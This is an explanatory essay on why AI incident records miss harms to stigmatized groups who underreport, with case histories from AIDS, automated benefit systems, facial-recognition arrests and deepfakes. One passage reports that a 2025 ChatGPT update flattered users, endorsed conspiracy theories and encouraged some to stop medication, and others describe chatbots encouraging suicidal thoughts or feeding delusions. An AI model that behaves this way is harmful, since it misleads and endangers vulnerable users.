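# Detecting early AI harms among stigmatized groups that underreport

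## How a harm becomes a report, and where stigma stops it

AI incident monitoring means collecting accounts of harm from AI systems so that developers, regulators and researchers can learn what goes wrong after release. It borrows from older schemes in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, where pilots, plant operators and doctors file reports that analysts search for patterns. Public records of AI incidents draw mostly on news articles, with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts, and nearly all of these depend on someone disclosing the harm.

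Some people have good reasons not to report harm. A report may reveal their illness, immigration status, criminal record or source of income, or anger the agency that pays their benefits. If a group suffers more harm than others but reports a much smaller share of it, an analyst who ranks groups by their reports will conclude that the most harmed group is the safest. Collecting more reports in the same way does not correct the ranking.

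*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people notice and report harm, how widely a system is used, and how often it does harm per use. Few people who run incident records try to separate these three factors. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), a proposal for detecting discrimination from individual reports, notes that existing incident databases do not typically analyse reporting behaviour.

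### Incidents, stigma and exposure

An AI incident here means an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025, but it also counts both harms and near misses. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual for editors of a well-known public archive, defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The definition includes the word "alleged" because the archive records public allegations and does not rule on each one.

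In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman called stigma an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", but added that it really needs to be described in terms of relationships. One of his examples is a professional criminal who looked over his shoulder before entering a public library, in case anyone he knew was watching, where a middle-class boy would have walked straight in. Goffman also distinguished the discredited, whose difference is already known or visible, from the discreditable, whose difference is not yet known to those around them. This distinction matters for incident reporting because filing a report can reveal a discreditable person's difference and so discredit them.

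Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, shifted the emphasis from the stigmatized person to the people doing the stigmatizing. They define stigma as labelling, stereotyping, separation of "us" from "them", status loss and discrimination occurring together, where one side has the power to impose them. Psychiatric patients may label their doctors cold and arrogant, but they lack the power to make the doctors suffer for it. Andersen, Varga and Folker (2022), in *On the definition of stigma*, accept most of this but would drop status loss and discrimination from the definition because they see these as consequences of stigma. If discrimination is part of the definition, the claim that stigmatized groups suffer more harm is partly true by definition, and nobody can test it cleanly.

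A working definition of a stigmatized group, for studying reporting, is people who risk shame, exclusion, punishment or loss of services if others learn about a trait or situation of theirs. Undocumented migrants, sex workers, people who use illegal drugs and people with psychiatric diagnoses can all meet this definition. Whether AI systems harm them more than others remains an open question.

Exposure is the opportunity for harm, measured as the number of people who could have been harmed, or of uses or decisions that could have led to the harm. It is the denominator of a harm rate. The reporting rate is the share of harmed people whose reports reach a given record. Underreporting means a reporting rate below one, which is normal for every record. It is uneven when the rate differs between groups or between kinds of harm, which makes comparisons between them unreliable.

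### Six filters between a harm and a public record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to reach a public incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Their list resembles an older one from the sociology of law. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) traced how an injury becomes a dispute through naming (seeing that one has suffered an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). They argued that most injuries drop out of this process long before any court or complaints office could know of them. The examples of AI harm below are invented unless a source is named.

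*Detection* requires that the harm be noticeable and, in most cases, that somebody notice it. Felstiner and colleagues describe shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when the workers stopped regarding this as normal. Stigma can also keep people from noticing a harm, by making them expect bad treatment. For example, a man with a criminal record might apply for a flat and be refused without explanation because screening software matched him to someone else's more serious conviction. Having been refused many times before, he would have no reason to suspect an error.

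*Attribution* requires the person, or someone close to the event, to recognise the harm as an AI failure. Stigma can lead them to blame the person instead. *The Power in Rural Place Stigma* describes how people with internalized stigma about mental illness come to endorse the stereotypes, apply them to themselves and expect rejection. If an automated assessment wrongly rejects a disability claim from a woman with depression, she may conclude that she presented herself badly or never deserved the money. Goffman similarly thought that shame arises when people hold the same standards as those who look down on them.

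*Recording* means that a trace of the harm is created and survives. Clinics, employers and police forces create most of these traces, and people who fear those institutions avoid them. For example, if an undocumented farm worker takes the wrong dose of a medicine because a translation app garbled the label, then recovers at home to avoid the hospital, no medical file will mention the app. *Keeping People Down, In (Line) and Out*, which concerns people missing from health care, follows Link and Phelan in treating stigma as a product of power and structure more than of patients' attributes. On this view, the missing file has as much to do with how the hospital treats people as with the worker's reluctance.

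*Disclosure* is the step at which the record reaches someone who reports it, and it is where the discreditable person has the most to lose. Suppose a gay teenager gets dangerous advice from a chatbot while living with parents who would throw him out if they knew he was gay. The evidence is the conversation log, which would reveal his sexuality. Depending on other people can prevent disclosure in a similar way. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyzed 1,331 AI incidents involving children and found none told in a child's own voice. Every account came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform. Children are not a stigmatized group as such, but like prisoners and benefit claimants, they need somebody else's cooperation to get a complaint reported. Surveys and natural experiments have measured some of the reasons people stay silent, and fear of consequences is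 only one possible reason.

Felstiner and colleagues suspected that widening access to courts mostly helps people who have already named their injury and blamed someone for it, and so may increase the inequality it was meant to reduce. An easier complaint form has a similar limit, because it helps people disclose a harm but does nothing for the man who never learned why he lost the flat.

*Capture* depends on whether the people who maintain a database come across the report. Of 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932, so the database depends heavily on what a small number of volunteers happen to read. News coverage favours stories in English about sudden, dramatic harm to articulate victims with resources. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of an incident that is unlikely to be captured, in which a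 credit-scoring model penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No resident can afford to pursue the matter and no journalist writes about it. Eventually the lender replaces the model, and nobody ever names the pattern. Stigma makes capture even less likely, since reporters and editors may doubt a source whom their readers already distrust.

*Scope*, the database's rules about what to admit, comes last. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to identify what happened, to whom and in what setting, and to require harm beyond ordinary friction. A study that reports a pattern without identifiable events goes into a separate category, "issues". The AI Incident Database gives an article warning about deepfakes in online relationships as an example of material that falls short, explaining, "We lack a specific example." These rules are sensible for an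 archive of events, and they do not require names; the guide favours anonymity where a victim's identity adds nothing. But they do not count anonymous survey totals as incidents, and stigmatized people can most safely give evidence in that form. If a charity surveyed sex workers and found that a third had lost payment accounts after automated risk checks, that percentage alone would not qualify as an incident, although one documented account suspension could.

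Losses at each filter multiply, so if half of all harms pass each one, about 1.6% pass all six. The actual loss is hard to establish, but there is one rough indication. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024, a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for that year. The estimate relies on an OpenAI figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also assumes that 60% of answers are unsatisfactory and that other chatbots and their users are similar. Two divided by 2.4 million is not a reporting rate, because the estimate counts conversations while both entries concern suicides, and many of the conversations would fail the scope rules because no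 documented consequence followed. Still, dividing the estimate by 100 would leave 24,000 conversations against two entries.

### Why the worst-harmed group can look safest

The six filters together determine the reporting rate, and the reporting rate enters a simple identity:

expected reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

The identity assumes one report per reporting person and no false reports. Two invented groups using the same AI system show what it implies.

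| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
| People harmed | 1,000 | 250 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected reports | 50 | 1.25 |
| Reports per 100,000 users | 5 | 2.5 |

The system harms members of group B five times as often as members of group A, but group B looks half as risky because its members report harms at a tenth of the rate. Dividing by the number of users, the usual advice for making counts comparable, does not help. It corrects for exposure, but reports per user still equal the harm rate multiplied by the reporting rate. Group B will look safer whenever the ratio of group A's reporting rate to group B's is larger than the ratio of group B's harm rate to group A's. If group B's reporting rate were 1%, the two groups would look equally risky. The record would show the true fivefold difference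 only if group B's reporting rate were 5%, the same as group A's.

Modest gaps at six successive stages can produce a tenfold gap in reporting, even if nobody silences the underreporting group outright at any stage. Suppose that about 61% of group A's harms that reach each stage pass it. About 5% then get through all six and become reports. If the rate at each stage is about 41% for group B, about 0.5% of its harms become reports.

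Group B makes up 4.8% of users and 20% of the people harmed, but it files only 2.4% of the reports. An analyst looking for groups that file more reports than their share of users would predict would miss it. Group B may also file no reports, since 1.25 is only the average number expected. If reports arrive independently, the chance of this is about 29%, and an analyst could easily mistake the lack of reports for a lack of harm.

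Reports alone can't correct this, because they yield one number per group and the harm rate and reporting rate are both unknown. Comparing a group with itself over time is safer. Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases cancel out between two periods. If group B's reporting rate stays at 0.5% and its reports per user double, its harm rate has probably doubled too, though with so few reports, chance could explain much of the increase. The comparison fails if the reporting rate changes. For example, if a police crackdown made group B half as likely to report harms, a doubling of harm would leave its reports per user unchanged.

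### Harmed first, harmed more, reporting less

Stigmatized groups may experience AI harms first, experience them more often, and report them less. Any one of these claims can be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence, but discussions of AI and marginalized people often treat them as one.

The claim that a group is harmed first is about dates. It would be true of a system that an agency tried on welfare claimants before extending it to everybody, even if the harm rate later turned out to be the same for all. Case histories can support the claim, provided that somebody has also looked for earlier cases elsewhere. The order matters for early detection because the group harmed first may also report less. Suppose people in group A report 5% of harms and people in group B report 0.5%. On average, one report then arrives for every 20 people harmed in group A and for every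 200 in group B. If a harm starts in group B, the first report may come from group A, after the system has spread, and the record will then show the wrong date and place of origin.

"More harm" is ambiguous, because group B has the higher rate of harm but group A has four times as many people harmed. Here it means a higher rate, which requires a denominator. *Stigma as a Fundamental Cause of Population Health Inequalities* (Hatzenbuehler, Phelan and Link, 2013) argues that stigma drives differences in health through psychological and structural pathways, and that studying one stigmatized condition and one outcome at a time has obscured its total effect. This is a reason to look for higher rates of AI harm in stigmatized groups, but those rates still have to be measured.

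Incident databases cannot settle the matter either. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found harm to vulnerable individuals in 34% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, to the public in 39% and to users in 35%, with overlap between the categories. These are shares of recorded incidents, so underreporting by vulnerable people would lower the 34%, while journalists' interest in stories about them would raise it. The size of neither effect is known. Entries also differ widely in how many people they cover. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) cites one about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, where the harm described is the use of the system rather than any single wrong match, so the entry could represent one person or thousands.

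The claim that stigmatized groups underreport is about the fraction of harms that get reported. To test it, a researcher needs a count of harms that doesn't come from reports, and then has to check what fraction of those harms appear in the record. A low number of reports from a group is not by itself evidence of underreporting, because a group that has suffered little harm also reports little.

### Waiting for reports and going out to ask

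Passive reporting, which relies on people to come forward, can work very well. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the reporting systems of the US aviation regulator. But bird strikes are hard to miss, aviation staff do much of the reporting, and the collisions carry no stigma. AI incident databases rely on news coverage, which itself mostly depends on someone coming forward. Some contributors to the AI Incident Database run keyword searches, which improves capture but doesn't change the five filters before and after it.

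Active monitoring means asking people about harm or measuring it, whether or not anyone has complained. Suppose a researcher draws 2,000 people at random from each group and asks about specific harmful events. On average, the sample from group B contains ten people who have been harmed, and the sample from group A contains two. Even if half of the harmed people in group B conceal it and everyone in group A is candid, the researcher counts five in group B and two in group A. That ranks the groups correctly, although with numbers this small chance could reverse the order. Group B's apparent harm rate is 250 per 100,000, a hundred times what the reports suggested.

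Asking people about harm also has weaknesses. Stigma affects who agrees to take part and what they admit, so severe enough concealment could reverse the ranking again. People also cannot describe a harm they never detected, such as a wrong match in a screening file. Finding those harms requires testing the system or inspecting its decisions. Questions about symptoms are also likely to change what people perceive, and perhaps the symptoms themselves, as Felstiner and colleagues noted when they considered how to find shipyard workers who were ill without knowing it.

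## Case histories of harms that reached marginalized groups first

A marginalized group gives early warning of a harm when the harm appears there first, somebody able to act hears about it, and it would otherwise reach other people. Testing a real case against this definition requires knowing who suffered the harm, when it began, when someone first complained, which channel revealed it, when officials accepted it, and whether wider groups suffered it later. The start date is usually the hardest to establish. For AIDS, the estimated start date moved back by years after the disease became public.

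### AIDS in the United States

The US Centers for Disease Control's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981), a short bulletin dated June 5, was the first published report on AIDS. It described five young gay men whom doctors at three Los Angeles hospitals had treated since October 1980, two of whom had died. All five had a pneumonia that in the United States struck almost only people with severely weakened immune systems, but none had an apparent reason for such weakness. The men did not know each other.

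Nobody had complained, because neither the patients nor their doctors knew that there was a new disease. The Los Angeles doctors noticed something odd and wrote it up with a CDC officer posted to the local health department. CDC itself was already receiving signs of the disease through doctors' requests for pentamidine, an unlicensed drug that treats this pneumonia. Sandy Ford, a drug technician there, handled the requests. Schultz and Bloch (2016) recount in *In Memoriam* that in early 1981 she noticed that requests were rising and that the patients were adult men rather than the children she was used to seeing. One New York doctor asked for a second course for a patient who had not responded to the first, which was unprecedented. Two weeks later, another doctor told her about five men who had both the pneumonia and Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer, and she told her supervisor.

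Ford's records gave early warning because CDC was the only US source of pentamidine, so every doctor who wanted it had to contact one office, and Ford knew what a normal month looked like. The rise in requests was visible without patients having to report anything or trust a government agency with the fact that they were gay. AI harms can also leave indirect evidence, such as a jump in appeals against benefit decisions, but little of it passes through a single office.

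CDC set up a task force in July 1981, wrote a case definition and searched for cases. By the end of 1982 it had found AIDS among people who injected drugs, women with infected male partners, recipients of blood products, and infants. In 1983, 21 months after the first report and before anyone had published the identity of the virus, the Public Health Service advised people at increased risk not to donate blood. This is about as good as early warning gets, because doctors recognized a harm in a stigmatized group and officials used what they learned to protect everyone who might need a transfusion.

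Doctors did not recognize the groups in the order the virus reached them, however. *HIV-1 Infection Among Intravenous Drug Users in Manhattan, New York City* (Des Jarlais, Friedman and colleagues, 1989) traces the virus among people who injected drugs back to the mid-1970s, with rapid spread from 1979 to 1983. Stored blood shows that gay men in New York also carried it by the late 1970s, so which group it reached first is unclear. *Are we anywhere near there yet?* (Drucker and Crofts, 2017) describes outbreaks of the same pneumonia among drug injectors in New York as early as 1978, which nobody recognized as AIDS. It adds that heterosexual adults and newborns were also dying of it unnoticed, so doctors recognized some of the "wider groups" later even though the harm to them had not begun later.

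Masur and colleagues (1981), in *An outbreak of community acquired Pneumocystis Carinii Pneumonia*, described 11 New York men who were drug users, gay or both, and whose cases came to the attention of infectious-disease consultants from July 1979 onwards. The paper, published in December 1981, named both groups as possibly at high risk. But according to Drucker and Crofts, few people paid attention to the role of injecting while AIDS was widely known as "gay-related immune disorder". They describe injectors as perhaps the most marginal group at risk, and say that criminalization and stigma kept them hidden. *Harm reduction in the USA* dates the first recognized AIDS cases among injectors to only several months after those among gay men. Those cases were few, though, and only in 1984 and 1985 did antibody tests show that about half of New York's injectors already had the virus.

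Even after doctors knew that people who injected drugs got AIDS, official counts missed many of their deaths. *A larger spectrum of severe HIV-1-related disease in intravenous drug users* (Stoneburner, Des Jarlais and colleagues, 1988) examined all narcotics-related deaths in New York City, whatever the recorded cause.

| Narcotics-related deaths, New York City | 1981 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as AIDS | 0 | 905 |
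| Other causes | 492 | 1,091 |
| Total | 492 | 1,996 |

Deaths from "other causes" rose by 599, many of them from infections, and the investigators found evidence implicating HIV. If HIV caused the entire rise, AIDS surveillance counted 905 of the 1,504 HIV deaths in this group in 1986, or about 60%. The true share could be higher if more people were using drugs by 1986, or lower if some of the 492 deaths in 1981 were already due to HIV.

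The history of AIDS supports the claim that marginalized groups can give early warning, but the warning came from the group with better access to doctors who would report it. The five Los Angeles patients had reached university specialists who thought their illness worth publishing. People who injected drugs were ill at around the same time, but doctors had other explanations for why a heroin user might die of pneumonia.

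### Three automated benefit systems

Discussions of AI and marginalized people often cite three government systems that wrongly accused benefit claimants of fraud or overpayment. Only the Dutch system used machine learning, and machine learning caused only part of the harm there.

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt (Australia) | MiDAS (Michigan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Self-learning risk model for choosing claims to check, plus strict rules that officials applied | Simple rule that averaged yearly income | Simple rules that compared records and averaged quarterly income |
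| Harm began | Mid-2000s; risk model added in 2013 | 2015 pilot, automated from 2016 | October 2013 |
| Complaints | By 2014 | By late 2016 | By 2014 |
| Channel | A lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists, two members of parliament | Online campaign, tribunal appeals, court cases | Legal clinics, a federal lawsuit, state auditors |
| Officials accepted it | 2019 to 2021 | November 2019 to May 2020 | Automatic findings stopped in 2015; errors conceded by 2017 |
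| Spread beyond claimants | No | No | No |

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and could demand all of it back over a small error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of their own contribution. Its risk model learned from past claims which new ones to send for a manual check, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Separately, fraud investigators targeted whole childcare agencies. In 2014 they stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one in Eindhoven, many of them of Turkish origin. The families' lawyer fought the cases one by one, and in 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation. That year a lawyer inside the tax authority also advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly, but the memo did not become public until 2020. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December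 2020, and the government resigned the next month, by which time tens of thousands of families had been affected.

Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by dividing the yearly totals held by the tax office by 26, although benefits depend on what a person actually earns each fortnight. Suppose a woman is unemployed and claims benefits for 13 fortnights, then finds work and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so averaging makes it appear that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she correctly reported earning nothing. She receives a debt notice unless she can produce old payslips. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging had no proper basis in law. Complaints surged around Christmas 2016, and volunteers collected accounts on a website called Not My Debt. In March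 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and because rulings at that level were not published, other claimants could not easily learn of it. Ministers conceded that averaging could not prove a debt only when a test case reached the Federal Court in November 2019. In May 2020 they promised to refund A$721 million.

Michigan's system, MiDAS, spread a worker's earnings over a whole quarter in much the same way and treated the resulting mismatch as a sign of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped checking once they were back at work, and it treated a failure to reply as an admission. The penalty was four times the sum in dispute. When the state re-examined 22,427 findings that no human had reviewed, it found that 93% were wrong. In April 2015, a few months before Australia began piloting its own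 version of averaging, workers and a trade union filed a federal lawsuit in Detroit over almost exactly the same error. The lawsuit was on public record, but there is no sign that the Australian government knew about it.

In one sense, these claimants were harmed first only trivially, because the systems applied to nobody else. The cases are better evidence of how long complaints took to be accepted, which was three years for Robodebt and at least five for the Dutch families. Officials in both countries had internal legal advice that supported the complaints. Requiring them to act on the existing complaints would have helped more than collecting additional ones.

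Robodebt and MiDAS also show why it matters whether "AI" includes software that follows simple rules. A database restricted to machine learning would exclude both, though the harm to a person wrongly accused of fraud does not depend on how the software reached its result.

### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

Police in the United States use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a large collection of photographs. The software returns similar faces, so a person it matches falsely will look like the suspect, and a witness shown that person's photograph is likely to pick it out. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, reported in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) that 15 people were known to have been wrongfully arrested this way as of June 10, 2026. It represents several of them.

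*More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (Yu and Wessler) lists 14 of these people with the date of each arrest. The first three were Nijeer Parks, arrested in New Jersey in February 2019, and Michael Oliver and Robert Williams, arrested in Detroit in July 2019 and January 2020. All three are Black. The public first heard of the problem in June 2020, when *The New York Times* told the story of Williams, the last of the three to be arrested. Detroit later settled his lawsuit and barred its officers from seeking a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup.

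On this evidence, Black people were harmed first and others later. When the ACLU counted seven people on the list, nearly all were Black. More white people were added as the list grew, including Jason Killinger, whom Reno police arrested in September 2023 after a casino's system matched him to someone else. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer said it was department custom to accept matches from reputable businesses.

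The case of Kimberlee Williams, a white grandmother in Oklahoma, complicates this. Security staff at a military base detained her in June 2021 on warrants from Maryland, a state she had never visited, and she spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges that December. She was the fourth of the 14 to be arrested but the last whose case became public, in 2026. At least four of the seven people on the earlier list must have been arrested after her. Anyone who used that list to estimate when the problem first reached white people would have put the date more than two years too late.

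Part of the delay may come from how well the use of facial recognition was hidden. A bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and a recipient ran a search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the match came from facial recognition, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. The police did not mention the technology when they applied for a warrant. A person in her position knows she is innocent but has no reason to blame software. ACLU of Maryland said there is "no telling how many more" have been through the same thing. The AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals* page dates her case to the arrest in June 2021. That is the right choice for a history of harm, but it means the figures for 2021 were still rising five years later.

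A wrongful arrest also creates a stigma where there was none. Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber whom police accused of trying to lure a child, had his arrest record wiped, yet the ACLU says that his mugshot is still online and that people still approach him about the case. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, tells of a 38-year-old father, "Nick", whose police report survived a judge's order to expunge it. People in this position have a strong reason to let the matter rest once they are free. (His case resembles one that the ACLU had mentioned in June, so it may not add to the 15.)

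Nobody knows how many searches police run or on whom, so nobody can calculate a rate from the list. Testing gave better evidence that false matches fall unevenly. In December 2019 the US standards agency NIST published results for 189 algorithms, many of which produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. These results came out six months before the first wrongful arrest became public and did not depend on any victim coming forward.

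### Sexual deepfakes before deepfake fraud

Deepfakes, in which software puts one person's face or voice on another's, began as a way to make pornography. A Reddit user posting under the name "deepfakes" shared face-swapped sex videos of actresses in late 2017, and *Motherboard* reported on them that December. Reddit closed the forum two months later. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% as pornography made without consent. All the people in the pornographic videos were women.

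The first widely reported fraud using the technology came later, in March 2019, when criminals imitated an executive's voice and persuaded the head of a British energy firm to transfer €220,000. Companies took notice in early 2024, when the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call on which the other participants were fakes. The technology had harmed women for at least a year before businesses began losing money to it, and for six years before they lost money on the scale Arup did.

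But the first known victims were film stars, who are marginalized in few other respects. They were recorded first because their videos were public, their faces were well known, and reporters could find them without a complaint. Victims who were not public figures were much harder to find. In 2020 the same company, by then renamed Sensity, found a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had produced fake nude pictures of more than 100,000 women, most of them apparently private individuals. Researchers found the pictures by searching for them, and many of the women may never have known the pictures existed.

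Women who spoke out also suffered for it. After a fake sex video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread in April 2018, she went to the police, who in her account were reluctant to register the complaint. She later wrote that she had begun to censor herself online. The United States did not pass a federal law against publishing such images until May 2025, more than seven years after the first reports. Few banks and employers seem to have treated the women's experience as a warning, perhaps because they saw it as a problem about pornography.

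### Two chatbot problems in spring 2025

Two problems with ChatGPT became known within weeks of each other, and they are the closest this field has to a matched comparison. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* compares them in detail.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users absurdly. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples on Twitter, many of them funny. By April 29, about a week after the update, OpenAI had withdrawn it and begun explaining publicly what had gone wrong.

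Around the same time, people on Reddit described partners and relatives who had come to believe, over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, that they had a divine mission or had awakened a conscious being. *Rolling Stone* reported on these accounts in early May and *The New York Times* on similar ones in June. Many of the episodes had begun before the April update, so withdrawing it could not have solved the problem. When the paper appeared in June, OpenAI had announced no measure comparable to the rollback.

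The paper conjectures that the platforms were partly responsible. Likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count, which showed that a great many people had seen the same fault. Reddit threads and magazine features presented one person's story at a time, and readers could take each as an exception. Unlike psychotic episodes, flattery affected almost everybody and made for entertaining screenshots. The paper also acknowledges the more obvious explanation that delusions are a harder problem and OpenAI had no simple fix.

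Stigma may be another reason, though the comparison cannot isolate its effect. A person who believes the chatbot's revelations does not think there is anything to report, and after recovering may not want an employer to know. This is presumably why so many of the early accounts came from relatives. Not everyone harmed belonged to a marginalized group beforehand. Some had no known history of mental illness and faced this stigma only as a result of the harm.

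On August 4, 2025, three months after the first press report, OpenAI acknowledged cases in which GPT-4o had failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it added reminders to take breaks. In October it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and said that it had worked with clinicians to improve the model's answers. With some 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 people, though the estimate does not show how many of them the chatbot had made worse. In November, families and former users filed seven lawsuits in California over suicides and delusions, and in December dozens of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "delusional outputs". OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. One problem was therefore fixed about a week after people complained, while OpenAI took three months to acknowledge the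 other and longer to change the model.

### Harms that reached ordinary or better-off people first

The flattering update is itself a counter-case, since it reached users of every background at once. Others are easy to find.

In driving automation, a well-off early adopter died before a marginalized bystander did, though the two deaths involved different systems. In May 2016, the owner of a Model S, an expensive car, became the first driver known to have died in the United States while using Tesla's Autopilot. The federal road safety agency opened an investigation the next month. Two years later, an Uber test vehicle in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, a homeless woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

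Lawyers were among the first professionals to get into public trouble over facts that a chatbot made up. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited nonexistent cases, which their opponents could not find. People without lawyers now account for a large share of known incidents of this kind. They have more to lose because they often turn to a chatbot when they cannot afford a lawyer.

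The Apple Card case shows how quickly a well-connected person can get a hearing. In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's. New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days. In 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination. The Eindhoven families, whose complaints were correct, waited about three years for the ombudsman's report.

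*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* gives an example from outside AI, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors first noticed it as a problem among vaccinated people in general. Later analysis of reports to the US vaccine safety system established that the added risk fell on younger men, who are not a stigmatized group. Splitting the reports by age and sex from the start would have shown this sooner, which is a reason to look for whichever group is harmed most without deciding in advance which it is.

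These cases seem to differ from the earlier ones in who was exposed first. Companies sell new products to people with money and curiosity, who are then the first to encounter the faults, while agencies and police forces apply new systems to people who cannot refuse them. If that is right, an investigator who wants to know where a harm will first appear should ask where the system will first be used, and marginalization matters mainly when it determines where that is.

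### The selection problem

These cases are on record because somebody noticed them. No such collection can include harms that never surfaced, which are the ones stigma is most likely to have hidden. The AI Incident Database's *Minority groups* page illustrates which harms get recorded. Its entries include racist advertisements on Google, a photo app's racial filters, and image searches that returned mugshots for "three black teenagers", all of which anyone with a phone or a browser could check. It also includes the risk scores that Chicago police assigned to hundreds of thousands of residents, which came to light only through official and media reports. If nobody had investigated a similar system, it would be missing from the database.

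The size of the distortion depends on two chances that nobody has measured. Let *m* be the true share of harms that begin in marginalized groups, *a* the chance that a harm beginning there ever surfaces, and *b* the chance for a harm that begins elsewhere. Then

share of known cases that began in marginalized groups = *ma* / (*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*)

Suppose 60 of every 100 harms begin in marginalized groups. If 10% of those harms and 50% of the others become known, there are 6 known cases that began in marginalized groups and 20 that began elsewhere, so harms appear to reach marginalized groups first only 23% of the time. Now suppose journalists and campaigners look especially hard for harms that began in marginalized groups, so the two rates are reversed. The known cases are then 30 and 4, and the apparent share is 88%, though the true share is still 60%. As with reports, collecting more cases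 in the same way does not correct the error.

Hindsight is a second source of selection. People remember the Los Angeles pneumonia cases because an epidemic followed, but doctors often notice odd clusters of illness, and most are not followed by an epidemic. To judge how well a complaint from a marginalized group predicts wider harm, one would need to know how many such complaints came before a wider harm and how many did not. Collections of famous cases almost entirely omit the second number. Even a harm that never spreads deserves a remedy, and Robodebt was worth stopping whether or not it threatened anyone else.

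Case histories can establish that early warning is possible, since one sound example is enough and AIDS is one. They can also show where particular warnings stalled. To measure how often harms reach marginalized groups first, a researcher would have to take every automated system that a set of agencies or companies introduced in a given year, including those nobody complained about, then follow the people exposed to each system and record who was harmed and when.

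## What AI incident databases and legal reporting duties capture

Researchers who study AI incidents mostly use three public databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC). All three depend mainly on news reports. Laws that require companies to report incidents directly to a regulator are recent and narrow.

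### How the databases gather entries

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on what its volunteers submit and on editors who decide which articles describe an incident. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 new entries for May, June and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618. The largest theme was scams and impersonation, with 27 entries. Eight entries fell under public-sector power, civil rights and automated institutional decisions, the theme that would include Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair.

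At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had come across reports of fake election videos there, then searched local coverage for earlier cases that the foreign press had missed. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. A similar search of welfare-rights charities' newsletters would presumably produce a cluster of benefit cases. Someone looking only at the database could not tell whether harm to claimants had risen or an editor had started looking for it.

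AIAAIC also reviews its entries by hand. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This definition excludes harms that victims keep secret. Li and colleagues add that AIID and AIAAIC both treat an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months rarely appear in either.

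The two databases were about the same size in 2023, when *AI for All* (2024) collected 575 incidents from AIAAIC in March and 551 from AIID in July. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the two databases in September 2026 and found 2,872 separate incidents since the start of 2016.

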